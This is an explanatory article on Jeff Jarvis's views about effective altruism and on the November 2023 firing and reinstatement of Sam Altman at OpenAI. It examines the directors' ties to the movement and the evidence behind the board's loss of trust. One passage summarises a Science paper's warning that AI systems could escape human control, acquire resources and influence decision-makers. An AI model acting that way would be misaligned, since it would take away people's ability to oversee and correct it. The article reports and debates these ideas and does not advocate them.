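# Jeff Jarvis on effective altruism and the November 2023 OpenAI board crisis

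## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023, and where does effective altruism come in?

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered Altman a job, and late the following Tuesday OpenAI announced that he would return. Two of the four directors who removed Altman had worked for or helped to run organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Part of the movement prioritises preventing an AI catastrophe, and many commentators decided within days that EA had caused the firing. That claim is still disputed.

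Jeff Jarvis, a critic of effective altruism, is an American journalist, an emeritus professor of journalism at the City University of New York and the author of the blog BuzzMachine. He discusses AI on two podcasts he co-hosts, *This Week in Google* (now called *Intelligent Machines*) and *AI Inside*. Jarvis regards OpenAI's disputes over safety as quarrels among people who share the unfounded belief that artificial general intelligence is on its way. How well this view fits the events of November 2023 depends on who sat on OpenAI's board and what powers they had.

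### A company under a charity's control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its founders had also considered a government project and a venture-backed start-up, according to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, a newsletter article from the Monday after the firing. They decided against a start-up because they did not want a single for-profit company to hold the technology they hoped to build.

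That technology was artificial general intelligence (AGI). OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other people use the term differently, for AI that matches or exceeds humans across most intellectual tasks, and some doubt that the term is useful.

OpenAI needed more money than donations provided. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors, according to *Not for Private Gain* (2025), an open letter in which legal scholars, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees opposed a later restructuring. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and had created a subsidiary to raise the money. Investors in this "capped-profit" company could earn a limited return, at most 100 times their investment for those in the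 first round, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board kept control of the subsidiary. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in it, and only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees agreed in writing that the Charter took priority over their financial returns.

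In an ordinary company, shareholders can vote out the directors, but OpenAI's nonprofit had no shareholders. Months before the board fired him, Altman (2023) said in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* that every director had a legal duty to further the mission of safe and broadly beneficial AGI, and that the "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". *Not for Private Gain* adds that humanity could not sue to enforce this duty, so enforcement fell to the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

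Microsoft had the most at stake of any investor. It had put in $1 billion at first and more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*, but had no seat on the board. The board could also decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, as Gizmodo reported in 2023. This mattered commercially because Microsoft's contract gave it no rights to AGI. OpenAI had also promised in its Charter to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first. A director who wanted to slow the company down, or even halt its main project, could therefore claim to be doing the job as OpenAI had defined it.

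OpenAI has since replaced this structure with one it announced on 28 October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit is now a foundation that controls a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. The foundation owns 26% of the corporation, and investors hold ordinary shares.

### From the firing to the new board

The nonprofit had eight directors in March 2019 and six in November 2023. Three of the six were employees: Altman, the president and chairman Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, had left in March 2023, and Platformer observes that the board had arguably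 shifted away from business interests by the time it acted.

On 17 November Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner removed Altman. In an announcement that day, the board wrote that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no example (OpenAI, 2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. Brockman lost the chairmanship and was to stay on as an employee, but he resigned within hours (Fortune, 2023).

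Altman's allies spent the weekend negotiating for his return. The talks failed on Sunday 19 November, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former chief executive of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that Altman and Brockman would run a new AI research division there. By mid-afternoon on Monday, more than 95% of OpenAI's 700-odd employees had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the two men came back. The signatories alleged that the board had told the company's leaders that letting OpenAI be destroyed could be "consistent with" its mission, a remark that is less strange in light of the Charter than it would be at most companies. Employees also had a financial stake in the outcome, because the firing had derailed a planned sale of their shares that valued the company at $86 billion.

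Sutskever changed sides that Monday. He apologised for his part in the removal and signed the letter against the board, though he was still a member of it.

Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced an agreement in principle for Altman to return under a new board, according to PBS's *Sam Altman reinstated as OpenAI CEO with new board* (2023). Fortune (2023) reported that he was formally reinstated on Wednesday 29 November. Bret Taylor, former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, also joined the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Microsoft, which previously had no one on the board, gained a non-voting observer.

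| Director on 17 November | Position | Part in the firing | Board seat after 29 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive | Removed by the others | No; returned as chief executive |
| Greg Brockman | President and chairman | Lost the chair, then resigned | No; returned to the company |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist | Acted against Altman, then recanted | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora | Acted against Altman | Yes |
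| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Acted against Altman | No |
| Helen Toner | Georgetown University | Acted against Altman | No |

Four directors ousted Altman, and three of them left the board. The fourth, D'Angelo, is still a director today, alongside Altman, who has since regained a seat. D'Angelo's staying on is easy to miss. CJR's *What the chaos at OpenAI says about the future of the industry* (2023), for instance, reports that three directors ousted Altman and all three left.

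Altman and Taylor also promised staff an independent review in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, and the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to conduct it. OpenAI published a summary in March 2024 but not the full report. According to the summary, the old board lost trust in Altman and acted within its discretion, but it acted in haste and without warning key stakeholders. People still argue about why the board lost trust in him.

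### Effective altruism and the words around it

Effective altruism (EA) developed around a group of philosophers in Oxford at the end of the 2000s. They first asked which charities do the most good per pound or dollar, and much of the movement's money still goes to global health. Some press coverage in November 2023 reduced EA to "earning to give", the idea of earning as much as possible in order to give it away. That is only one strand of EA, and none of the accounts of OpenAI's directors depends on it.

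EA donors look for problems that other funders neglect, and they were funding research on the long-term dangers of AI well before ChatGPT existed. According to Platformer, they feared that AI progress would speed up and compound, producing a superintelligence before anyone had prepared for it.

Effective altruists often draw on two further ideas. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. Longtermism is the view that the interests of people who may live in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. In the argument that combines them, the people yet to be born may vastly outnumber those alive today if humanity survives, and extinction would deprive them of their lives as well as us of ours. Even a small cut in the chance of extinction could therefore be worth more than a great deal of good done in the present. Critics object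 to this last step in particular because it lets speculative harms to hypothetical people outweigh certain harms to real ones.

People can hold one of these ideas without the others, though. Someone can give to malaria charities on EA grounds but reject longtermism, or fear extinction by AI simply because they don't want to die. In May 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. So fear of AI catastrophe alone is poor evidence that someone is an effective altruist.

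Some critics group effective altruism with several related movements. The philosopher Émile P. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four are older futurist movements, which variously hope to improve human biology, to merge with or be transformed by machine intelligence, and to spread through space. Rationalism here means an internet community devoted to reasoning better, many of whose members worry about AI. Torres and Gebru argue that these movements share people, history and a vision of the future, that they inherit ideas from twentieth-century eugenics, and that they drive the race to build AGI. A common objection is that the label covers both people who want to speed up AGI and people who want to stop it, so it is little help in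 predicting which side someone would take in a dispute like OpenAI's.

By the week of the firing, the label "effective altruist" had become damaging. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, had defrauded customers of his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, of billions of dollars, and a jury had convicted him two weeks earlier.

### How many effective altruists were on the board?

Accounts of how many directors were effective altruists or had ties to the movement ranged from none to nearly everyone who had voted on the firing. Shortly before the firing, an OpenAI spokesperson told the technology site VentureBeat that "None of our board members are effective altruists." Afterwards, the news site Semafor counted three directors with deep ties to the movement, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo, and described Sutskever as broadly sympathetic to the movement's views on AI. Fortune (2023) more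 cautiously reported that "at least two" directors, McCauley and Toner, had ties.

The movement's formal connection with the board was by then six years old. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy (2017), a foundation aligned with EA and funded largely by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, recommended a grant of $30 million to OpenAI over three years. Under the agreement its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversaw its work on safety and governance. The foundation was frank that it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership and not from the money. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to the sister of Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI and later a founder of its rival Anthropic, and that Amodei and a second OpenAI researcher, Paul Christiano, advised the foundation. (Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's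 board today.)

Toner joined the board in 2021, the year Karnofsky left it. She had worked at Open Philanthropy and spoken at EA conferences. According to the profile *Who is Helen Toner*, she had also described herself as an effective altruist in the past. Her employer at Georgetown had received large grants from Open Philanthropy. Most of this appears in *How AI Doomerism Caused OpenAI’s Sam Altman Firing Fiasco*, a Daily Beast opinion piece hostile to her. Her employment at Open Philanthropy is not in doubt, but the piece's claim that she "likely directed" much of the foundation's spending on AI risk is a guess based on a job description.

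McCauley was tied to effective altruism as a trustee of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other EA projects. She joined its board in 2021 and was still on it when she voted to remove Altman. Early in 2024, the charity's chief executive announced in *Upcoming changes to the EV US and EV UK leadership teams* that McCauley would be leaving, and that she had wanted to leave about a year earlier but had stayed to see the organisation through the aftermath of FTX. She was already a director of OpenAI in March 2019, so the trusteeship cannot be what first brought her there.

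The evidence that D'Angelo was an effective altruist is much thinner. In Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, the journalist Garrison Lovely found three points in Semafor's case: D'Angelo had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook, he sat on the board of Moskovitz's software company Asana, and he was said to have voiced similar worries about AI. None of the long-time effective altruists Lovely asked thought D'Angelo was one. Lovely also searched the movement's main online forum and found 87 mentions of Toner, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo, though this is a crude measure. In a passage in the Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Tasha McCauley* entry, the blogger Scott Alexander, who is close to the movement, was unsure how to count D'Angelo, who had never explicitly identified with EA but seemed to have taken its side in the fight.

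Sutskever shared some opinions with effective altruists, but he is not known to have held a job, grant or trusteeship in the movement. He had long believed that advanced AI could threaten humanity's existence. Lovely replied to Semafor that Alan Turing and Stephen Hawking had also worried about superintelligent machines, and that nobody would put them on the list.

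## What did Jarvis say about the firing and about safety at OpenAI?

Jarvis discussed the firing on a podcast on 22 November 2023, the day after OpenAI announced that Altman would return. He later addressed safety at OpenAI directly in a blog post from about May 2024, written after the leaders of a safety team left, and in a question to Altman's biographer in April 2025. He wrote about Altman and AGI again in two blog posts in 2026. These are a small part of his output on AI, which he discusses on air nearly every week and has also written about elsewhere.

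### The podcast in the week of the firing

The podcast was episode 743 of *This Week in Google*, a show on Leo Laporte's podcast network, TWiT. TWiT's episode notes, *Competitive Pantomime* (2023), described the discussion as an "OpenAI deep dive" and listed the articles behind it. These included an account of Altman's "whiplash week", an analysis by the technology writer Ben Thompson of what Microsoft had gained, and a report that Altman had argued with Toner before the board acted. TWiT later released the discussion as a clip, *Altman's Whiplash Weekend* (2023), and listed the participants as Laporte, Jarvis, Ant Pruitt and Paris Martineau.

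TWiT's notes show that Jarvis took part, but they contain no transcript and no comment by him on the firing. They are a poor guide to his opinion, since hosts often bring up an article in order to disagree with it. The same is true of the notes for the following week's show, *Giant Red Ties* (2023), which list a report that OpenAI had made a technical breakthrough before the firing. It is impossible to tell from the notes whether Jarvis blamed effective altruism that week, and his later remarks can't settle the question because he was responding to other events by then.

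### The departures of May 2024 and *Demote the doomsters*

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, and Jan Leike resigned a couple of days later. They had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI set up to work out how people could control AI far more capable than themselves. Fortune (2024) connected the departures with the firing, saying that safety had clearly remained a point of contention after Altman's return.

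Jarvis commented on the departures in *Demote the doomsters*, a post on BuzzMachine. ("Doomster" is his hostile word for someone who thinks AI may destroy humanity.) The post is undated in his *Posts about ai*, but he probably wrote it in the second half of May, because he mentions the safety team's departure, a new paper in the journal *Science* and the voice of GPT-4o, a model OpenAI had announced on 13 May. He spends most of the post attacking the *Science* paper and uses OpenAI as an example near the end.

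"Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", a paper with 25 authors, warned that people could irreversibly lose control of AI systems, and that unchecked AI could end in large-scale loss of life or even human extinction. Jarvis called this "a perilous mix of technological determinism and moral panic". Technological determinism is the belief that a technology shapes society regardless of what people choose to do with it. A moral panic is a wave of exaggerated alarm about some threat to society, and new media have often set one off.

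Jarvis contrasted the *Science* paper with "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. Its title describes a language model as a program that strings likely words together without understanding them. Jarvis credited the four with laying out the "real, present-tense risks" of AI, which he listed as bias in a model's inputs and outputs, people's tendency to treat the program as a person, fraud, harm to the workers who clean the data, and environmental damage. He thought the *Science* paper had glossed over all of these.

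The harms on Jarvis's list have identifiable victims now, and researchers can measure many of them without settling whether machines will ever outthink humans. Extinction is a forecast that people who doubt AGI is coming have little reason to accept. Still, the two concerns are compatible, since a government could regulate the treatment of data workers and also require tests for dangerous capabilities. Jarvis's post is largely about attention, and his objection is strongest where the two concerns compete for something scarce, such as a newspaper's attention, research money or legislators' time.

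Jarvis thought the *Science* authors concentrated on the technology and neglected what people do with it, even though, he said, the internet's problems had "everything to do with human misuse". He also accused them of reviving two ideas from media theory: the third-person effect, which is people's tendency to think that media sway others more than themselves, and the hypodermic theory, which treats a message as an injection that works on a passive audience. He saw both in the warning that AI could "gain human trust, acquire resources, and influence key decision-makers". He found the warning condescending, because he thought the doomsters imagined a machine smarter than everybody "except perhaps them". The comparison with media theory fits the fear of mass persuasion, but it has little bearing on the fear that AI could acquire resources, which doesn't depend on a gullible public.

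Finally, Jarvis criticized alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act on human values. He saw it as a technical fix for a problem that technology had created, and he expected it to fail. He argued that AI is a general machine like the printing press, and that nobody can foresee every bad use of a machine that people can ask to do anything. Gutenberg, he said, could not have designed movable type to refuse to print propaganda. He considered foolproof guardrails impossible because "there are too many fools among us". Jarvis made much the same point on *Radio Davos*, a World Economic Forum podcast, where he attributed the danger to human frailty, saying "we can be dangerous with it".

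From this he concluded that the law should not hold the makers of AI models responsible for everything anyone does with them. Such a rule, he argued, would favour rich companies, which can afford the insurance, and distract from users' responsibility. He had argued similarly in January 2024, when he testified to a US Senate subcommittee about AI and journalism. In *In the echo chamber*, his post about the hearing, he recalled that the authorities once punished printers for what they printed, then held booksellers responsible, and only later authors. He thought responsibility for AI should generally lie with the user, but that a company might bear some of it for how it presents a product. For example, Google had put its chatbot Bard next to its search engine, which may have led the lawyer Michael Cohen to treat Bard as a search tool and accept the false legal citations it produced.

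*In the echo chamber* also contains Jarvis's complaint that AI companies had "rushed their services to market without sufficient research about impact and harm". Some of OpenAI's safety staff also worried about haste, though they had different harms in mind. So although Jarvis criticizes doomsters, he objects only to caution that rests on a belief in AGI.

Jarvis's case against guardrails addresses people who misuse a tool, but the *Science* paper also warns of AI that escapes everyone's control, including its user's. A printing press never does anything by itself. Jarvis assumes that AI won't either, but that is the point in dispute, and his post contains little argument for it. If foolproof guardrails really are impossible, people who fear catastrophic misuse have more to worry about as AI becomes more capable.

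### "The same cult"

Jarvis found it hard to separate talk of AI safety from the egos of the men who build AI, most of them white and wealthy. In a parody of their reasoning, he had them boast that their machine would destroy worlds, ask for investment on that basis, and add, "let me write the laws that will govern what I do". On this view, warnings of catastrophe help AI's makers convince investors that the product is immensely powerful and legislators that only its makers understand it well enough to regulate it.

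This fits a chief executive who warns of extinction while raising billions of dollars, as Altman did in 2023, better than it fits a researcher who gives up a senior post. Such a researcher may stay in the industry, though. TWiT's notes for the 29 May 2024 episode of *This Week in Google*, *Giggle Pants and Chortle Skorts* (2024), list the news that an OpenAI researcher who had resigned over safety was joining Anthropic, a rival developer.

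Jarvis wrote that all of OpenAI was full of true believers in "the BS of AGI and so-called x-risk", meaning existential risk. He thought the safety team believed in doom more fervently, "but everyone there seems to be in the same cult". He criticized reporters for taking the word "safety" at face value when they covered the team's departure, and for failing to look into TESCREAL, Torres and Gebru's name for a bundle of futurist movements.

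Jarvis hedged here with "seems", named no employee, and cited no reporting from inside the company. The departing leaders' words partly support him. Fortune quoted Leike as writing that it was long overdue for people to get "incredibly serious about the implications of AGI". Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI "that is both safe and beneficial". Both men assumed AGI was coming, as Jarvis would predict. But Leike left with a warning and Sutskever left expressing confidence, so their shared belief did not determine how far they trusted OpenAI to act on it.

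Critics of the TESCREAL label object to its breadth, but it is useful to Jarvis, who wants to place OpenAI's safety team and the colleagues they quarrelled with inside one system of belief. He does not single out effective altruism in the post, or mention the board or the events of November 2023. A reader could reasonably apply "the same cult" to the directors who fired Altman, but Jarvis does not do so in the post.

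### The question to Altman's biographer

Jarvis discussed the firing on 2 April 2025, when Keach Hagey came on the podcast, by then called *Intelligent Machines*. Hagey, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter, had written a biography of Altman, *The Optimist*, and the newspaper had just published an extract about the firing. According to TWiT's *Intelligent Machines 813 transcript* (2025), Laporte recalled that Jarvis had asked a week earlier whether another author's book revealed what had happened behind the scenes. When Laporte sent him Hagey's extract, Jarvis wanted her on the show at once.

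Jarvis first asked Hagey how Sutskever and Murati regarded Altman, noting that they were technologists and he was not. Hagey agreed that Altman was mainly a fundraiser and a visionary, though he had studied computer science at college.

Jarvis then came to what he called his other big question, and declared his own position before asking it: "I'm not a believer that AGI is going to happen." He went on to say that "the definition of safety to me has been mangled". When people talked about safety, he could not tell whether they meant the present-tense kind, as in "Stochastic Parrots", or the TESCREAL kind, which he placed "two centuries ahead". He wanted to know which of these people at OpenAI had in mind when they worried about safety, and therefore about Altman. (Software produced the transcript, which has "Tess Greal" for TESCREAL, and TWiT warns that it may not be word for word.)

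Hagey replied that she too found the word slippery. She thought a sense that AGI was near had influenced the board's behaviour, but that effective altruism had not driven it.

In 2024 Jarvis had asserted that OpenAI's safety team was a more fervent part of a cult. In the interview he asked what the people worried about safety had meant, and allowed that their concerns might be "down to earth". The interview is the more careful of the two statements, and the one that bears directly on the firing. His alternatives were too narrow, though. People at OpenAI who feared AGI generally expected it within years or decades, and hardly any were planning for the twenty-third century. Some disputes also fit neither description. If a company releases a model without completing its own safety review, a director might object because of bias, because of a possible future catastrophe, or simply because the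 company broke its own rules.

Later in the interview Jarvis asked whether Hagey had found a satisfactory definition of AGI, or of artificial superintelligence. Hagey replied that "it moves". She offered one definition, a system that does most tasks better than a human, across all types of task, but said OpenAI increasingly acknowledged that nobody really knew what AGI was. Richard Campbell, a guest host, joked that people could then declare its existence whenever they felt like it. The exchange supports Jarvis's complaint that the term is too vague to build a company on. It gives less support to his prediction that AGI will never happen, because a vague term makes that hard to test too.

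Several remarks about effective altruism in the same conversation came from Laporte rather than Jarvis. Laporte brought up Hagey's account of the investor Peter Thiel warning Altman, a few weeks before the firing, that effective altruists had taken over half the company. He also asked whether people who worry about future humans neglect the ones alive today, which sounds very like Jarvis. He told listeners that Jarvis had explained on earlier shows "why effective altruists aren't really altruistic". That is good evidence that Jarvis had criticised the movement on air, but the wording is Laporte's.

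### What Jarvis still holds in 2026

Jarvis still dismisses AGI. In *Rethinking intelligence*, a 2026 post, he called it "AGI, or BS for short" and praised a paper by Yann LeCun, Judah Goldfeder, Philippe Wyder and Ravid Shwartz-Ziv. LeCun is a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a company called AMI Labs. The four argue that human intelligence is not general, because each person is good at some things and very bad at others. They also argue that a system has finite energy for learning, so it will do better by concentrating on a limited set of tasks than by spreading that energy over an unlimited number.

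Jarvis took from the paper a positive idea of how to make AI safe, which *Demote the doomsters* had lacked. LeCun believes that the builders of a specialised system can limit its power by limiting what it does. Jarvis called this the more mature view, in which even intelligent machines "are still machines with plugs to pull". This is consistent with his earlier pessimism about guardrails. He had said that a machine is impossible to make foolproof if people can ask it to do anything, and a specialised machine does not have that problem. But OpenAI's chatbots are general in this sense, whether or not they ever amount to AGI. LeCun's approach offers an alternative to them but no way to make them safe.

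Later in 2026 Altman published a set of principles for OpenAI, and Jarvis responded with *Technology Does Not Belong to the Technologists*. Altman had written that AI would let people do far more than steam engines or electricity had. Jarvis called this "the hubris of the present tense" and mocked Altman's leap from a "mythical AGI" to universal prosperity. Altman had also written that OpenAI might at times have to trade some of people's empowerment for more resilience. Jarvis took this to mean that Altman would "hold onto power because he knows best". He wrote that democratisation comes through government and the vote, and that companies cannot supply it.

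Jarvis disagrees with the doomsters, but he has never been an ally of Sam Altman, the chief executive they worried about. He calls the technology itself amazing. In 2024 he proposed bringing the humanities and social sciences into a discussion that AI developers had dominated, and he is now editing a series of books for Bloomsbury Academic with that purpose. The first authors include Rumman Chowdhury, who works on the ethics of algorithms, and Charlton McIlwain, a historian of Black Americans' part in computing. Jarvis also expects the developers to matter less over time. He argues that once a technology becomes familiar, its inventors fade into the background and what matters is what everyone else makes with it.

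## Did effective altruism cause the firing?

Effective altruism probably did not cause the firing. The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on what Altman told them, and much of their evidence came from two executives with no known role in the movement. But some directors thought AGI might be close, which made them less willing to tolerate a chief executive they distrusted.

### The accusation in November 2023

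Vinod Khosla, OpenAI's first venture investor, blamed the movement during the crisis. In an opinion piece for The Information, he wrote that the directors' "religion of 'effective altruism' and its misapplication" could have delayed the benefits of AI, such as free doctors for everyone. Khosla also thought that founders run the best companies and that the wrong board can damage a company, so he might have condemned the firing whatever the directors believed.

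A columnist for The Daily Beast was blunter, writing that the removal was "not about misconduct; it was about ideology". An OpenAI executive had said that the board was not responding to malfeasance, and the columnist concluded that its complaint about Altman's candour was a pretext and that its real motive was fear of superintelligence. The executive's statement was poor evidence of a pretext, because a board can stop trusting a chief executive who has committed no malfeasance. The columnist also cited the choice of Emmett Shear as interim chief executive as evidence of this motive, because Shear had said he wanted to slow AI development sharply.

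In the Wall Street Journal article *How Effective Altruism Split Silicon Valley—and Fueled the Blowup at OpenAI*, McMillan and Seetharaman (2023) described effective altruism as a movement that had divided employees and executives at AI companies. This is a milder claim than saying it caused the firing, since a movement can worsen a dispute without being the reason for a dismissal.

Altman's side also promoted the accusation. Chris Lehane, a crisis-communications specialist who advised Altman that week, has insisted that rogue effective altruists staged a coup, according to Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz's 2026 New Yorker article.

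None of these are Jarvis's words, and none of his known remarks blames effective altruism for the dismissal.

### What the directors held against Altman

Keach Hagey, Altman's biographer, gave Jarvis and his co-hosts a much fuller explanation in April 2025. According to TWiT's transcript, Hagey began with a year-long struggle over who should sit on the board. Whenever the directors proposed a new member, Altman rejected the candidate and suggested one of his friends. The directors doubted that a board chosen this way could oversee him.

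They also believed that Altman had misinformed them about safety. OpenAI and Microsoft had set up a joint safety board to review products before release. Hagey said that several times Altman either failed to mention a problem or told the directors that a product had passed review when it had not. In *OpenAI #12*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed examples from Hagey's reporting. For instance, Altman claimed that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, but Toner found that it had approved only one.

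In another case, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. Altman briefed the directors for hours without mentioning it, and McCauley heard about it only when an employee took her aside as she left the meeting. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz quotes this account from Farrow and Marantz.

Altman also personally owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies. The directors had assumed that it belonged to OpenAI, and Hagey said they needed months to find out from Altman and his executives who owned it. His ownership troubled them because he had told Congress that he had no financial stake in OpenAI. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.

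These grievances had built up over a long time. In Hagey's account, the more immediate cause was evidence from Sutskever and Murati. Al-Sibai summarises how it reached the board in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*. Sutskever called Toner and suggested she talk to Murati. Murati told Toner that Altman had brought a human resources representative to their one-to-one meetings for weeks, until she promised not to share certain information with the board. Sutskever and Murati later sent sympathetic directors long files of evidence by self-deleting email.

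Hagey told Jarvis that Sutskever's examples came mostly from screenshots of Murati's messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. In one example, Altman had told Murati that OpenAI's legal department thought GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, did not need to go through the joint safety board, but the company's top lawyer denied saying so. Murati also told the directors that Altman would say whatever got him what he wanted from someone and, if that failed, would try to undermine that person.

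The four directors voted on a video call on 16 November, the day before they told Altman. Even then, the other three worried that Sutskever might be a spy testing their loyalty. The directors never properly explained the decision to the staff, or even to Murati, whom they were asking to take over. Mowshowitz interprets Hagey's account to mean that they kept quiet largely to protect Murati as a source. Their silence made it easier for other people to attribute a motive to them.

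None of these complaints depends on effective altruism. Directors of a bank or hospital would also object if their chief executive misreported safety reviews or hid that he owned a fund that carried the organisation's name.

### The attempt to remove Toner

A dispute about Toner connects effective altruism to the firing more directly. In October 2023 Toner co-wrote a paper that said the launch of ChatGPT had pushed other companies to rush out products, and praised Anthropic for holding back its own chatbot. According to *The OpenAI Board Member Who Clashed With Sam Altman Shares Her Side*, a Wall Street Journal interview reprinted by Kanebridge News, Altman told her that she had harmed OpenAI by criticising it so publicly. He then approached other directors about removing her.

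When the directors compared notes, they concluded that Altman had misled one of them about another's opinion. In Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner to leave, but McCauley had not said so. A person familiar with Altman's view told the New Yorker in 2023 that Altman admitted to having been clumsy but had not tried to manipulate the board.

The Wall Street Journal also reported that OpenAI executives were discussing Toner in a Slack channel that Sutskever could read. Shortly before the firing, he saw them write that effective altruism was the real problem and that the company needed to get rid of its associations with the movement.

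Mowshowitz, who takes seriously the danger that AI could kill everyone, calls the story of an effective altruist coup a "false narrative" that Altman's allies spread. He allows that effective altruism may have contributed to the firing in one way, whatever the directors themselves believed. Altman and his allies may have feared the movement so much that Altman tried to force Toner out and lied to the board in the process. The Slack messages fit this theory, but they don't show that Altman himself objected to Toner because of her connection with the movement. His stated objection was that her paper had damaged the company.

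Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who had given millions to nonprofits with links to effective altruism, did connect the movement to the crisis, which he said showed "the fragility of voluntary EA-motivated governance schemes". But he was commenting on how OpenAI had arranged its governance, not on why the directors used their power when they did.

### Explanations from Toner, a law firm and trial witnesses

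In the Journal interview, soon after the crisis, Toner said that the board had acted because it did not trust Altman, not because of safety. She declined to give details. She did explain her remark that the company's collapse could be consistent with its mission, which had alarmed OpenAI's staff. A lawyer for OpenAI had warned her that she could be breaching her duties if the company fell apart. She took this as intimidation, and answered that the mission was to benefit humanity and did not require OpenAI to survive.

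Toner was more specific in May 2024, when she told *The TED AI Show*, a podcast, that Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and in some cases lied outright (Fortune, 2024). Her best-known example was that the board had learned about ChatGPT on Twitter. But an executive might honestly have thought ChatGPT too minor to report, because OpenAI's staff had regarded it as a low-key research preview and developers had been able to use the underlying model for months. She also alleged that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, which would be harder to excuse. She and McCauley made similar accusations in *The Economist*, and OpenAI's new board rejected them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*.

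The law firm WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people for its review. According to OpenAI's summary, it found that the decision to fire Altman came from the loss of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. That finding contradicts the Daily Beast's theory that the directors punished Altman for going too fast.

OpenAI had a commercial interest in this finding, since customers might worry about products that had frightened the company's directors. The New Yorker also reported that many current and former employees were shocked by how little OpenAI disclosed, and one board member spoke of a possible "need for another investigation". But Toner, who had no reason to help Altman, had already said that the board did not fire him over safety.

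WilmerHale's finding can be consistent with Hagey's account, in which safety reviews come up repeatedly, because a director can object to a false statement about a review without thinking the product is dangerous. Mowshowitz, for example, thinks it was defensible to release GPT-4 Turbo without the joint safety board's approval, but not to misreport the lawyer's opinion.

But Mowshowitz goes too far in arguing that either the board had a duty to fire Altman or its members are lying about what happened. WilmerHale concluded that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". The directors could have been truthful about their reasons without having been obliged to fire him.

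Several of the people involved gave their reasons under oath in 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company of abandoning its charitable mission. Ortutay and O'Brien (2026), in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, reported Toner's testimony that there was "no one single cause", but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. McCauley gave much the same reasons, saying "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

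Murati testified that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". He had thought about removing Altman for at least a year before the vote, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), so the quarrel over Toner's October paper cannot have been his original reason.

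Altman disputed this description of him and testified that he was honest and trustworthy. Quartz (2026) reported that he also testified that the board had given little justification beyond saying he had been less than forthcoming. The jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, but the verdict did not settle why the board had fired Altman.

Toner and McCauley have an obvious motive to defend effective altruism by saying they acted on evidence and not ideology. Sutskever and Murati did not have that motive, though both had fallen out with Altman. Sutskever's memo is especially useful because he wrote it before the firing, when nobody yet needed to answer the charge of an effective altruist coup.

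### Ties, stakes and motive

People who blamed effective altruism often treated three claims as one: that directors had ties to the movement, that its beliefs influenced how much they thought was at stake, and that those beliefs caused the firing.

Toner's and McCauley's ties to effective altruism are well documented. OpenAI's statement that no director was an effective altruist drew ridicule even before the firing. Gizmodo's *‘Magic Intelligence in the Sky’* cited, among other things, a 2020 post Toner wrote for an effective altruism website. The denial may have been accurate about what the directors called themselves, since Toner had begun to distance herself from the movement in recent years, but it was misleading about their connections.

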